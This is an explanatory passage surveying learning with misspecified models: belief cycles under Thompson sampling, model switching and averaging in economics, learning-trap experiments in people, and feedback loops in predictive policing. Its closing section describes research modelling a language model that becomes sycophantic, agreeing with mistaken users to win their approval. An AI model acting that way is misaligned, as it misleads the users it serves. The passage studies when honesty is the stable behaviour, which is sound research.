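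For example, suppose the true average of every action is 0, and three models predict averages of (1, −2, 0), (0, 1, −2) and (−2, 0, 1). Models 1, 2 and 3 recommend actions 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Model 2 is right about action 1, while model 1 is off by 1 and model 3 by 2, so data from action 1 favour model 2. Similarly, data from action 2 favour model 3, and data from action 3 favour model 1. The eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, so belief is pushed outward, but it can't settle on any one model because each model's action produces data that favour the next.

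This is the structure of rock–scissors–paper, which biologists and economists study with the *replicator equation*, where a strategy's share of a population grows if it earns more than the average. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) connected the equation to Bayesian updating. Under Thompson sampling, the average drift in belief follows the replicator equation if a model's payoff is minus its KL divergence under the agent's current mix of actions. When losses outweigh gains in rock–scissors–paper, as they do here, the population approaches the edge of the set of possible shares and then circles it forever, with each strategy in turn making up almost the whole population (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003, *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*).

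Each period of near-certainty lasts longer than the one before, a pattern that *Cyclic dominance in a two-person Rock-Scissors-Paper game* (2016) also describes. In the belief example, each period is about three times as long as the last. While the agent is nearly certain of model 1, model 2 gains on it by 0.5 per round and model 3 falls behind by 1.5. When model 2 takes over, model 3 is three times as far behind as model 2 was when the period began. The agent's average mix of actions never settles either, because each action's share of all rounds so far keeps swinging between about 8% and 69%.

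This example is also too noisy to meet the conditions of the matrix theorem, but a version with smaller averages, and rewards that vary much less than the models assume, would meet them and still cycle. The theorem can therefore support only the weaker conclusion that belief approaches the edge. Chen, Yi and Ma (2026), in *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point*, state their result for the replicator equation in this weaker form, using the same symmetric matrix multiplied by −2. They note that when the matrix has both positive and negative eigenvalues, some paths may reach the balance point while others go to the edge.

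Dai and colleagues' conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that fails the test for one kind of behaviour may still show it. A complete classification would be difficult even without noise. The replicator equation has 49 possible patterns for three strategies, according to Chen and colleagues, and the general case with more than three remains unclassified. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that simulations with four strategies can be chaotic. However, lock-in on a given model is possible with any number of models if that model fits the data from its own action strictly better than every rival does, and this condition is easy to check.

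### How often a balance point exists

To find out which outcomes are typical of large sets, Dai and colleagues consider drift vectors whose entries are all random and independent, with positive and negative values equally likely. They prove that m models then have a balance point with probability

2^(1−m).

The probability is one half for two models, one quarter for three and 1 in 512 for ten. The proof uses the fact that m such vectors can be combined to give zero in essentially only one way. The coefficients can serve as probabilities only if they all have the same sign. Every pattern of signs is equally likely, and the signs are all the same in two of the 2^m patterns.

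Even when a balance point exists, belief may be pushed away from it, so lasting fluctuation among all ten models is even rarer under these assumptions. Dai and colleagues conclude that when the set of models is large, belief will usually end up on one model or a small group. In the 2025 version of the paper, they had already found that belief can cycle among several models that fit equally well, although in simulations the agent could still choose good actions.

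Correlation between the entries in a drift vector does not by itself invalidate the formula. Assuming that the entries are independent is unrealistic, because each one includes the reference model's KL divergence. If the reference fits an action badly, all the entries for that action tend to be high together. But the formula is a special case of Wendel's theorem, which allows such correlation. *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (Tikhomirov, 2023) states the theorem for independent vectors that are each as likely to point one way as the opposite way. *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls* (Kabluchko and Tarasov, 2026) shows that even the vectors need not be independent, provided that reversing any of them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

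That symmetry is harder to justify. Suppose that under each action one of ten models, chosen uniformly at random, fits badly and the other nine fit about equally well. Reversing a drift vector would turn one bad fit into nine, so the reversed vector never occurs. A balance point then exists only if each model fits badly under exactly one of the ten recommended actions, which has probability 10!/10¹⁰, or about 1 in 2,800.

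Links between the vectors can matter even more. If one model is true, no action's data favour a rival over it on average. The chance of a balance point among all the models is then zero, as long as some recommended action distinguishes the true model from each rival. But if ten models follow the pattern of the main example, with each model fitting its own action best and its rivals fitting that action equally well, a balance point always exists.

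The number of available actions also limits how many models an agent can keep fluctuating among. Models that recommend the same action share a drift vector, so ten demand models that recommend only two prices between them have two distinct vectors. Barring exact coincidences, no mix of two prices can balance the evidence among more than two models, so a seller with only two prices can't keep fluctuating among three or more.

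## Agents that average their models or switch between them

An agent with several models can average their predictions, or keep using one model until the evidence against it is strong enough, rather than draw one at random as in Thompson sampling. Most of the work on these agents comes from economics, where a model usually contains unknown *parameters*, numbers that the agent estimates from the data while using the model.

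### An average forecast that moves the price

Cho and Kasa (2017), in *Gresham's Law of Model Averaging*, study a policymaker who forecasts the price of an asset. The price follows

p_t = δz_t + αE_t p_{t+1} + σε_t,

where z_t is an observed fundamental such as the dividend, E_t p_{t+1} is the forecast of the next price, and ε_t is noise. The feedback strength α, between 0 and 1, measures how far the forecast moves today's price. The fundamental changes slowly, and on average its next value is ρ times the current one, with ρ also between 0 and 1.

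The policymaker has two models. Both say that the price is βz_t plus noise, and both ignore the effect of the forecast. In the constant-parameter model, β never changes, so each new price alters the estimate less as the sample grows. In the time-varying model, β drifts at random, so the estimate keeps reacting to recent prices. The true parameters δ, α and ρ are constant. If the policymaker used only the constant-parameter model, its estimate would converge to

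β* = δ/(1 − αρ),

and the model would then be correct.

Instead, the policymaker averages the two forecasts, with weight π on the time-varying model, and updates π by Bayes' rule. Let β₀ be the constant-parameter estimate and β₁ the time-varying one. Putting the averaged forecast into the pricing equation gives

p_t = {δ + αρ[πβ₁ + (1 − π)β₀]}z_t + σε_t.

The true coefficient on z_t therefore moves whenever the estimates move. Suppose β₀ has settled at β* while β₁ has wandered to β* + ξ. The true coefficient is then β* + αρπξ. The constant-parameter model is off by αρπξ and the time-varying model by (1 − αρπ)ξ, so the time-varying model is closer when αρπ is above one half. The evidence balances at

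π = 1/(2αρ).

Cho and Kasa use α = 0.96 and ρ = 0.99 in their simulations, so the balance point is a weight of about 0.53 on the time-varying model. If β₁ is 0.1 too high and that weight is 0.9, the true coefficient rises by about 0.086, which leaves the time-varying model off by 0.014. If the weight is 0.2, the coefficient rises by 0.019 and the model is off by 0.081. As in the two-action loop, the evidence moves belief away from the balance point on both sides. If αρ is below one half, no weight is large enough to make the time-varying model fit better, and the loop disappears.

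The evidence for the time-varying model when its weight is near one is much stronger than the evidence against it when its weight is near zero. When the model has most of the weight, each change in its estimate moves the price in the same direction, which seems to justify the change, so the estimate wanders further. A small-step calculation, not in the paper but based on the updating rule, shows that the variance of the estimate's movements is about 20 times as large at a weight of one as at a weight of zero.

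In this loop the forecast changes the distribution of prices itself, whereas an action in a bandit problem only selects which of several fixed reward distributions the agent samples. The constant-parameter model is correct only while the policymaker gives its rival no weight. Because its truth depends on what the policymaker believes, the earlier proof that no rival can gain on a true model on average doesn't rule out the rival gaining on this one.

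### How the time-varying model takes over

Cho and Kasa argue that the time-varying model eventually dominates even if its initial weight is very small. When that weight is near zero, the constant-parameter model fits better as long as its estimate stays close to β*. An unusual run of shocks can push the estimate away, and the time-varying model then adapts to the new prices faster and gains weight. The distance the estimate must move is proportional to the typical size of ξ, so it shrinks as the time-varying model's assumed drift gets smaller. When the weight is near one, it moves away only after a long period in which the time-varying model forecasts worse than its rival, and a smaller assumed drift does not make this easy in the same way. They conclude that as the assumed drift approaches zero, the share of time that the policymaker spends near full confidence in the time-varying model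 approaches 100%.

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the paper's other result that the weight converges to either zero or one with probability 1. New prices move the constant-parameter estimate less and less, so escapes from zero become rarer as the sample grows and may stop altogether. The simulations are a better guide to what happens over a realistic period. Cho and Kasa ran 10,000 simulations of 2,000 periods each for various sizes of assumed drift, always starting from even weights. The time-varying model came to dominate in more than 80% of simulations with an assumed drift variance of 0.00001 per period, and in about 60% with a variance of 0.0005. But its dominance made prices 93% more volatile at the higher variance, compared with 13% at the lower one.

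Evans, Honkapohja and colleagues had already found this kind of takeover in *Bayesian Model Averaging*, which simulates a different market where the price depends on what people expected in the previous period. Updating selected one of the two models, often the time-varying one when feedback from expectations was strong enough. The same comparison of errors suggests that the feedback coefficient must exceed one half in this market too for the time-varying model to take over. In the textbook version of this market, producers who expect a high price supply more, which lowers the price, so feedback is negative and updating should select the constant-parameter model.

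A policymaker who estimated the amount of drift, instead of choosing between none and a fixed amount, might still not find the truth. Cho and Kasa calculate the best rate of adjustment for one forecaster when everyone else adjusts at a given rate. In a simplified version of their market, the two rates are equal somewhere between 0.10 and 0.15, so no forecaster gains by treating the world as more stable. The time-varying model is wrong, because the true coefficient keeps returning towards β* instead of drifting freely. But it returns slowly, and at an adjustment rate of 0.07 a deviation takes about 200 periods to halve. According to a companion paper, *Model Averaging and Persistent Disagreement* (Cho and Kasa, 2017), forecasters would need centuries of data to detect their mistakes.

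### Keeping a model until a rival fits much better

*Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba 2021) studies an agent that uses one model at a time. The agent updates its beliefs about that model's parameters by Bayes' rule and chooses the action that looks best. It also tracks the *Bayes factor*, which is the likelihood of all past data under a rival model divided by their likelihood under the current one. If a model has unknown parameters, its likelihood is an average over their possible values, weighted by the prior. The agent switches models when the Bayes factor exceeds a fixed threshold, and it can switch back under the same rule. It does not average the models because Ba doubts that people can attach sensible probabilities to contradictory world views, such as Earth-centred and Sun-centred astronomy.

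A model *persists* against a rival if an agent that starts with it has a positive probability of eventually using it forever. In the main self-confirming example, with ν = (1, −1), γ = (−1, 1) and true averages of 0.6 and 0.2, γ can persist against ν but not against the true model. Each play of action 2 raises the true model's log Bayes factor against γ by 0.32 on average, so the agent abandons γ after about ten plays even with a threshold of 20.

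A decoy does better because an agent that uses it plays an action for which the decoy and the true model make the same prediction. The Bayes factor therefore stays at exactly 1, and the agent never switches.

Ba proves that this difference is general. With a suitable prior on its parameters, a model can persist against any single rival, including the truth, if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that is *p-absorbing*. An equilibrium is p-absorbing if an agent that never considered another model would have a positive probability of eventually playing only that equilibrium's actions. A good fit is not enough, because any error in predicting the data the agent keeps producing adds up until the true model passes the threshold. A higher threshold delays the switch but does not prevent it.

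Some self-confirming equilibria are not absorbing. In an example from Ba's *Online Appendix for "Robust Misspecified Models"* (2025), an agent chooses between actions 1 and 3. Its reward is the absolute value of an outcome that averages 1 under both actions. Its model assumes that the average is ω minus the action, where ω is 1, 2 or 3. If ω = 2, the model is right about action 1, and the two actions look equally good. But while the agent plays action 1, ω = 1 and ω = 3 fit the data equally badly, so the odds between them fluctuate with no trend. Whenever ω = 1 becomes more probable than ω = 3, action 3 looks better and the agent switches to it. Because the agent can never settle on action 1, its model cannot persist against the true model.

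### Why a simple false model can outlast a flexible true one

The prior over a model's parameters matters because the agent may abandon the model if its likelihood falls too far behind a rival's before the agent has learned those parameters. Suppose a model has ten possible parameter values, all equally likely at first, and one of them is exactly right. In the long run, only the right value contributes much to the model's average likelihood, which is therefore about a tenth of the likelihood under that value alone. A rival that contains only the right value reaches a Bayes factor of about 10 against the model, so an agent with a threshold of 3 switches to the rival.

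Ba shows that a model can persist against every possible rival only if the parameter values that support its absorbing equilibria have an initial probability of at least 1 divided by the threshold, or one third here. A correct model with ten equally likely values fails this condition, while a decoy without unknown parameters meets it automatically. The result also assumes that no action traps a switching agent away from the equilibrium.

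Leaving a flexible true model does no harm if the agent switches to a sharper version of the truth, but the rival may be false. In one of Ba's applications, a person chooses among left-wing, centrist and right-wing news outlets without fully recognising their bias. The true political state is in the middle, which her initial model allows for, but a rival model includes only the two extremes. If she starts nearly certain of one extreme, the false two-state model is almost certain to replace hers permanently. Lowering the threshold would not necessarily help, because it makes both true and false models easier to abandon.

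Ba also finds that overconfidence is more likely to persist than underconfidence. The earlier worker, whose true ability is 1 and true return to effort is 2, illustrates why. Suppose her effort must be a whole number, so she chooses the one closest to what she believes the return is.

| Believed ability | Effort | Return that fits her output | Next effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (overconfident) | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
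| 2.5 (overconfident) | 1 | 1.14 | 1 |
| 0.25 (underconfident) | 2 | 2.67 | 3 |
| 0.25 (underconfident) | 3 | 2.46 | 2 |

The overconfident worker can settle on an effort of 1. Her model then predicts her output exactly, so it can persist even with the true model as a rival, although she earns 0.5 less per round than she would at an effort of 2. The underconfident worker cannot settle at any effort level. No single return fits her output at efforts of both 2 and 3, so evidence against her model accumulates until she abandons it for the true one. This contrast depends on effort coming in steps. If the underconfident worker could choose any level, she would settle at about 2.54, where her false model would also fit perfectly.

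How the agent compares models also affects these results. If it compared only the best-fitting parameter values, a rival that included all the current model's predictions and some others would never fit worse. Ba shows that when outcomes are continuous, no model could then persist against every rival, however high the threshold. Averaging each model's fit over its prior penalises this flexibility. Similarly, Jin shows that when models have a continuum of parameters, an agent that switches in Ba's way settles on the model with the smaller *learning coefficient*, a measure that is lower for explanations that require fewer exact coincidences.

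### Several rivals at once

An agent that might keep a true model when facing any one of several rivals may be certain to abandon it when facing them all together. In Ba's example, an agent starts with the true model and can take a free action or a slightly costly one. The following numbers are one way to fill in the example. Three outcomes are equally likely whatever the agent does, and outcome 1 brings a loss of 3. The costly action costs 0.1, so the free action is better. All the rivals are right about the costly action but wrong about the free one. The switching threshold is 1.5.

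| Chance under the free action | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Rival 1 | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Rival 2 | 0.383 | 0.567 | 0.050 |
| Rival 3 | 0.383 | 0.050 | 0.567 |

If the agent considers all three rivals, it switches after one round, because for every outcome, one of the rivals gave it a much higher probability than the true model did. The winning rival's Bayes factor is 2.7 after outcome 1 and 1.7 after outcome 2 or 3. Every rival overestimates the probability of outcome 1 under the free action, which gives that action an expected loss of at least 1.15. The costly action has a total expected loss of only 1.1, so the agent chooses it. All the models make the same predictions for that action, so the Bayes factors stop changing and the agent keeps losing the extra 0.1 every round.

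Against a single rival, the true model has about a 63% chance of surviving if the rival is number 1, and about a 44% chance if it is number 2 or 3. It can survive because one outcome that is unlikely under the rival cuts the rival's Bayes factor to 15% of its previous value, and the factor seldom recovers. If the agent considers rivals 2 and 3 together, it is certain to abandon the true model within three rounds. The first appearance of outcome 2 or 3 pushes one rival's Bayes factor over the threshold, while each appearance of outcome 1 raises both factors by 15%, which is enough to cross it after three rounds.

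Ba states the example for cases where the number of rivals exceeds the threshold by more than one, which requires at least three rivals, but two are enough with these numbers. Raising the threshold for switching solves the problem. If the current model is exactly right about the data, each rival's likelihood ratio averages 1, and the chance that the ratio ever exceeds the threshold is at most 1 divided by the threshold. With two rivals and a threshold of 10, the true model therefore has at least an 80% chance of never being replaced. Ba proves that if the threshold is larger than the number of rivals, the original condition for persistence, an absorbing equilibrium, is again sufficient with a suitable prior.

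### Testing a model without a rival

Ba's agent gives up a model only when another one fits better. The agent in Cho and Kasa's *Learning and Model Validation* (2015) tests its current model against the data and ignores how well the others would have done. The test measures how much the model's parameters would have to change to fit the latest data, averaged over several periods so that one unusual shock does not cause a rejection. If the model fails, the agent picks a new one at random, usually with better odds for models that have forecast well.

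One example is a central bank that dislikes both inflation and unemployment. Only unexpected inflation actually lowers unemployment, so planning for higher inflation doesn't help. One of the bank's models includes a trade-off between inflation and unemployment that the bank could exploit, and using this model leads to inflation of about 5%. The other model has no trade-off, so zero inflation is the best policy under it. That policy is right, but the model leaves out the effect of unexpected inflation.

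In a simulation where the bank averages the two models, starting with equal prior probabilities, it favors the second model for a while but ends up believing the first. Surprises in inflation produce a real correlation with unemployment that only the first model can capture. When the bank tests its models instead, it starts with the first and keeps it until a run of shocks makes its estimates move unusually fast. The test then rejects the first model, the bank switches to the second, and inflation stays near zero. The second model can also fail the test, but this is so unlikely that in practice the bank never switches back.

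Cho and Kasa's general result estimates how long an agent uses a model before rejecting it. They assume that the agent can adjust each model's parameters until the model fits the data produced by its own use, so that only rare runs of shocks lead to rejection. The average time until rejection grows roughly like e^(S/ε), where ε is the rate at which the agent updates its estimates and S measures how improbable the necessary shocks are. If ε is 0.1, this time is on the order of 22,000 when S = 1 and 485 million when S = 2. As ε shrinks, the agent uses the model with the largest S almost all the time.

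A model can last a long time without being a good one. In the paper's second example, the bank is unsure how to interpret the relation between inflation and unemployment, and testing leads it to the wrong model. In the asset market, the constant-parameter and time-varying models become equally durable as the assumed drift approaches zero, and the policymaker uses each about half the time. Cho and Kasa point out that even choosing between the two by coin toss would be better than averaging them. In their analysis, averaging almost always leads to the time-varying model.

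Testing would also break the lock-in in the main example, though the durability result does not apply there because ν and γ make fixed predictions. For an agent that uses γ, the gap between predicted and actual rewards reaches two standard errors after about six plays. For ν, whose error is half as large, it takes about 25 plays. An agent that changed models whenever the gap reached that size would switch forever and use ν about four fifths of the time. Its average regret would be about 0.08 per round, compared with 0.4 for an agent stuck on γ. Such an agent would reject a decoy only by chance.

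### An agent that suspects all its models are wrong

Suspicion can also enter the choice of action directly. One common approach, called *robust control*, imagines that the true reward distribution P is worse than the model's distribution Q, but treats large departures as less plausible. It gives an action the value

min over P of {E_P[R] + KL(P‖Q)/λ},

where λ is the agent's concern that its model is wrong. For a normally distributed reward with mean m and variance σ², this works out to m − λσ²/2. The more the agent worries, the more it avoids noisy actions.

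The cycles that Lanzani found arise because λ depends on how much of the past data the agent's models leave unexplained. For example, suppose an agent correctly believes that a safe action always pays 0.8. Its model of a risky action predicts an average payoff of 1 with variance 1, but the true average is 0. The agent prefers the risky action when λ is below 0.4. Each risky play leaves an average of 0.5 in log-likelihood unexplained, while each safe play leaves nothing. If λ is twice the average unexplained amount per round, it equals the share of rounds in which the agent has taken the risky action. Once that share passes 40%, the agent switches to the safe action. Safe rounds then lower the share, which makes the model seem to fit better, and the agent tries the risky action again. This cycle repeats forever, and the agent earns an average of 0.32 less per round than if it always played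 safe.

That is still better than having no concern, which would keep the agent on the risky action at a loss of 0.8 per round. Lanzani finds that when agents judge their models too leniently, their behaviour converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, as if they had no concern. An agent that judges its models too strictly can mistake ordinary sampling noise for a failure of those models, and may then avoid a risky action that is better.

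In the main self-confirming example, this kind of concern doesn't change the agent's choice. Both actions have normally distributed rewards with variance 1, so concern lowers the value of each by λ/2. An agent that is nearly certain of γ still values action 2 about 2 more than action 1, however badly γ has predicted its rewards. Concern can change the choice only if one action looks more exposed to error than another.

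In *Complexity and Misspecification*, Fudenberg and Mudekereza (2026) combine this changing concern with a dislike of complex models, and find that penalising complexity can eliminate Lanzani's cycles. As Jin describes it, the penalty applies to the worst-case models the agent imagines, so it does not simply shorten the agent's own list of candidates. Fudenberg and Mudekereza also find that a preference for simplicity tends to favour safety, which can raise long-run welfare. In the example of the safe and risky actions, an agent that settled on the safe one would avoid the loss of 0.32 per round. But if the risky action really did average 1, the agent would earn 0.2 less per round by playing safe, and would never discover its mistake from the safe action.

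## Evidence from people and deployed systems

People in experiments often hold on to a harmful mistake because they stop trying the action that would correct it. There is much less evidence of the stronger loop, in which the data favour a false model over its rivals, and hardly any experiments give participants explicit rival models to choose between.

### Good beans that players avoid

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, asked 88 students to play BeanFest, a computer game in which players survive by eating good beans and avoiding bad ones. The beans vary in shape and number of speckles, and each kind always adds or removes 10 units of energy. Players learn what a bean does only if they eat it. After three rounds with the same 36 beans, the students sorted beans into good and bad without further feedback. They were right about 77% of the bad beans but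 only 61% of the good ones. Guessing would have scored 50%.

A player who mistakes a bad bean for a good one eats it and discovers the error, but a player who mistakes a good bean for a bad one avoids it and doesn't find out. A second experiment with 208 students tested this explanation by showing half of them what each rejected bean would have done. The gap between good and bad beans disappeared in that half but remained large in the other half.

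In another experiment, 75 students first read a tip, supposedly from an earlier player, about round beans with few speckles. Some were wrongly told that these beans were good. By the fourth encounter, they were avoiding the beans as much as students who had been correctly warned. Others were wrongly told that the beans were bad. Most of them kept avoiding the beans, and this group later classified the beans far less accurately than any other group did. Part of this effect came from trust in the tip itself, since the tip still predicted students' answers after Fazio and colleagues accounted for how often each student had eaten the beans.

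These false beliefs lasted because players did not test them. No bean produced data that favoured a false belief over the truth. The players were not given a set of models to compare and had to form their own impressions of which kinds of bean were good.

### Rules that use only one feature

People can also get stuck on a general rule. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, had 101 online participants play beekeepers who visited a series of hives and decided whether to harvest honey from each hive. The bees differed in four features, such as single or double wings. A particular combination of two of these features marked the dangerous bees, which made up a quarter of the varieties. Harvesting earned 2 cents if the bees were friendly and lost 10 cents if they were dangerous.

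Suppose bees are dangerous only if they have both double wings and stripes, but a player pays attention only to the wings. Half the double-winged varieties are dangerous, so harvesting from them at random loses 4 cents on average, and the player sensibly avoids them all. The other half are friendly, so this rule gives up a third of the available honey, but it looks perfect to the player because it never leads to a sting.

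In a test after 64 trials, players who had received feedback only on the hives they harvested chose correctly 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for players who had also received feedback on the hives they avoided. The first group's choices fitted a one-feature rule more closely than the second group's. The first group estimated on average that 36% of hives were dangerous, and the second estimated 28%, while the true figure was 25%. The first group did not earn significantly less, partly because a few players with full feedback harvested from almost every hive and took heavy losses.

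The one-feature rule is a decoy because it is wrong only about the hives that players avoid when they follow it. The belief therefore goes untested, as in BeanFest. But sampling more hives would help only players who can imagine that two features matter together. Others would still see double-winged bees as a bad gamble. The experiment did not have players weigh one rule against another, so it does not show which alternatives they had in mind.

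In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) report further experiments in which people kept falling into this trap despite changes designed to prevent it. FORRT's replication page for the paper lists two successful replications. One, by Ostrowski and colleagues in 2023, found a difference of 0.46 standard deviations between the feedback groups, compared with 0.60 in the original.

### What helps people escape

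According to *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning* (Hayes, Young and colleagues, 2025), the changes that failed in 2018 included giving each variety unique markings, making outcomes partly random and hiding some features. Some of these changes left the trap as common as before, and others made it harder to learn anything.

Hayes and colleagues had more success by letting people watch another player. Their first experiment had 174 participants and a similar beekeeping task. After 64 trials, about a third were using the correct two-feature rule, a third were using a one-feature rule, and the rest followed no clear rule. Participants then watched a simulated player's choices without seeing the results. Among those using a one-feature rule, nearly 40% of those who watched a player use the correct rule adopted it, while 93% of those who watched a player use their own rule kept it.

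Imitation cannot fully explain this. In a second experiment, with 150 participants, trapped players watched someone use an equally incomplete rule based on the other relevant feature. About 30% of them discovered the correct rule, which nobody had shown them. They had also begun to harvest from more hives. Players who already knew the correct rule ignored demonstrations of worse ones. This is what we would expect of a decoy, since a few trials of the avoided action can expose it.

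The groups were small, however, and the 40% in the first experiment was only about ten people. In *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025) found that watching a partner use the best rule helped some trapped learners, but most stayed trapped. The main obstacle was working out the rule from the partner's choices. Hayes and colleagues suggest that their own participants found this easier because they watched long blocks of choices without making decisions in between.

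Being more willing to explore also helps. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task* (Liquin and Gopnik, 2022) found that preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a task with a learning trap, and learned its true structure better. Exploring in such a task can reduce immediate rewards, so those who learn more don't necessarily score higher.

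### Evidence that supports a preference, and evidence people ignore

*Biased Preferences Through Exploitation* describes three experiments that come close to a self-confirming loop, in which outcomes strengthen the belief behind the choice. A guided first phase made one of two options look more rewarding, and participants then chose freely. Their initial preference lasted when most outcomes were positive, but not when most were negative.

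The two-model theory predicts this pattern when each model predicts better results from its own action than the other model does, because good results then support the model that led to the choice and poor results count against it. But a person with no model could behave the same way by repeating a choice after a good result and switching after a bad one. The preference may also have lasted because participants rarely sampled the other option. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would have to measure what people expect from both options as the evidence comes in.

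A wrong model can also survive evidence that plainly contradicts it. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) asked people to judge how likely a project was to succeed after a positive test result. Only 15% of projects succeeded, and the test was right 80% of the time. The correct answer is about 41%, but many people ignore how rare success is and answer 80%, a mistake known as *base-rate neglect*. Participants then had 200 rounds of feedback, in which about 58 projects would test positive and 24 of those would succeed. Someone who believed the answer was 80% should expect 46 successes.

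Many participants nevertheless stayed far from the correct answer. Others who received the same feedback but did not know the two percentages at the start ended up closer to it. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel conclude that a wrong mental model makes people confident in their first answer, so they pay less attention to the feedback. This differs from both kinds of loop because the participants' answers had no effect on which outcomes they saw, and the data favoured the truth. The participants also had no explicit rival model to compare with their own. A Bayesian agent that gave the correct answer a nonzero initial probability would have learned it from this feedback, so the experiment identifies a cause of persistent error that the theory of bandit loops leaves out.

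### Risk aversion, forgetting and too few trials

A dislike of losses does not seem to fully explain the accuracy gap in BeanFest, because it could make players avoid doubtful beans without believing that they are bad. The final test asked for a judgement and carried no risk, and the gap disappeared when players saw what they had missed, although the stakes during the game were the same. Risk aversion still seems to feed the loop by reducing exploration. In a version with 137 students, Fazio and colleagues changed the stakes so that good beans gained 10 points and bad ones lost 2, or good beans gained 2 and bad ones lost 10. Students accepted 73% of beans when losses were small and 63% when they were large. The accuracy gap was smaller with small losses but did not disappear.

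*Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021) found that the one-feature trap was weaker where losses were frequent, even when participants knew in advance how common losses were. One would expect the opposite if fear of losses were the main cause.

Fazio and colleagues also showed players new beans that were equally similar to known good and bad ones. The players tended to call them bad, which a general negative bias explains. Avoidance during the game cannot be the whole reason, because the players did this even with full feedback.

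Any explanation based on forgetting must also account for why the gap depends on feedback. Players with full feedback had just as many beans to remember, yet they recalled good and bad ones equally well. But they also saw more outcomes, so forgetting and scarce data together could still explain the gap. Fazio and colleagues describe a neural network that learned the same beans. With feedback on every bean it made no errors, but with feedback only on the beans it "ate", it identified almost all the bad ones but only 70% of the good ones. The network had no aversion to risk. In simulations of the beekeeping task, Rich and Gureckis gave one learner as much feedback as a trapped learner received, but on randomly chosen trials. It did not develop the bias, which suggests that the bias depends on which outcomes a learner sees, not how many.

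More time does little to help. Hayes and colleagues cite data from a similar task in which fewer than 5% of people who fell into the trap early escaped during a long series of further trials. Liu and colleagues (2025) also report that the trap persists even when people have many opportunities to explore. This would be expected if trapped players rarely choose the actions that could correct their error. Inexperience alone is therefore a poor explanation, although a laboratory session cannot show that the error would last forever.

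Selective attention is a more serious complication because it may be part of the cause. In simulations by Rich and Gureckis, the one-feature trap disappeared when they stopped the learner from shifting its attention towards features that had seemed useful. *The role of attentional processes in the emergence and prevention of learning traps* tracked the eye movements of 324 participants in two experiments and again found that many people settled on a one-feature rule. In the two-model theory, an agent makes full use of every reward it receives, whereas a person who has stopped looking at a feature may learn nothing even from an informative result.

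### Patrols and crime records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. If officers record more crime wherever they patrol, the records will partly reflect the earlier patrols. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) model this with an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day, the department draws a ball, puts it back and sends a patrol to the matching neighbourhood. If the patrol discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour.

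If patrols are equally likely to discover crime in both neighbourhoods, the share of patrols sent to neighbourhood A settles at a level that depends on early luck. If the urn model starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. But if patrols are even slightly more likely to find crime in A, the share sent there approaches 100%, whatever the starting share.

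The runaway can be very slow. Suppose a patrol discovers crime with probability 0.5 in A and 0.4 in B, and the urn starts with ten balls of each colour. The number of balls for B then grows roughly as the number for A raised to the power 0.8 (0.4/0.5). By the time A has 10,000 balls, B has about 2,500 and still gets a fifth of the patrols. When A has a million, B has about 100,000 and gets 9%.

Residents' crime reports can weaken the effect because they enter the records even if no patrol is nearby. Suppose residents report crimes in both neighbourhoods every day in the same 0.5 to 0.4 proportion. If these reports add as many balls as daily patrols of both neighbourhoods would, A's share of patrols settles at about 58%, close to its 56% share of crime. If they add a tenth as many, A's share settles at about 76%. Ensign and co-authors also find that reports reduce the distortion but do not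 remove it.

Their correction is to ignore a larger share of discovered crimes in places with more patrols. When a patrol discovers a crime in A, the department adds a ball for A with a probability equal to B's current share of the urn, and vice versa. If 90% of patrols go to A, one in ten discoveries there counts, compared with nine in ten in B. This exactly offsets the difference in patrols, so the share sent to A settles at 0.5/0.9, or 56%.

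Unlike the two-model loop, the urn has no rival models, only a count for each neighbourhood. B is still tested, because patrols continue to visit it and find crime there. The error is to treat the counts as a measure of crime when they also depend on how often patrols visit. Dividing each count of discovered crimes by the number of visits would reveal the true rates of 0.5 and 0.4. When the rates differ, the final outcome does not depend on early luck, so this case is more like uniform dominance than lock-in. Whether it is a failure depends on the goal. A department that wanted only to discover as many crimes as possible would be right to send every patrol to A, but Ensign and co-authors want patrols to be in proportion to crime.

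Their evidence consists of proofs and simulations. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined arrests from a randomised trial in Los Angeles that compared the software's predictions with those of human analysts. It found no significant difference in the racial and ethnic make-up of arrests. There were more arrests in the places the software chose, but not after adjusting for the higher crime rates there. Two of the three researchers had helped found the company that sold the software. The comparison does not test for a runaway loop, which would require following how patrols and records changed each other over a long period.

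Predictive policing systems that rely only on residents' reports can also make distorted predictions. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated such a system with survey data from Bogotá. Because victims in some districts were less likely to report crimes, the predicted hotspots could move away from districts with high crime and low reporting. This error can arise without any feedback from patrols, so an uneven allocation of patrols does not by itself show that a feedback loop caused it.

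### A language model that learns from approval

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies Berk–Nash equilibrium to *sycophancy*, the tendency of a language model to agree with users who are wrong. In this theory, an AI system can agree with a mistaken user or correct the mistake. Users approve with probability p_S if it agrees and p_H if it corrects them. The system seeks approval, but it wrongly assumes that if agreement wins approval with probability θ, correction wins it with probability 1 − θ.

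If the system agrees in a share s of rounds, the value of θ that best fits its data is

θ = s·p_S + (1 − s)(1 − p_H).

The system prefers to agree when θ is above one half. Honesty is the only stable behaviour when p_H > 0.5 > p_S, meaning that honesty wins approval more than half the time and agreement wins it less than half the time. If the system could learn the two probabilities separately, p_H > p_S would be enough.

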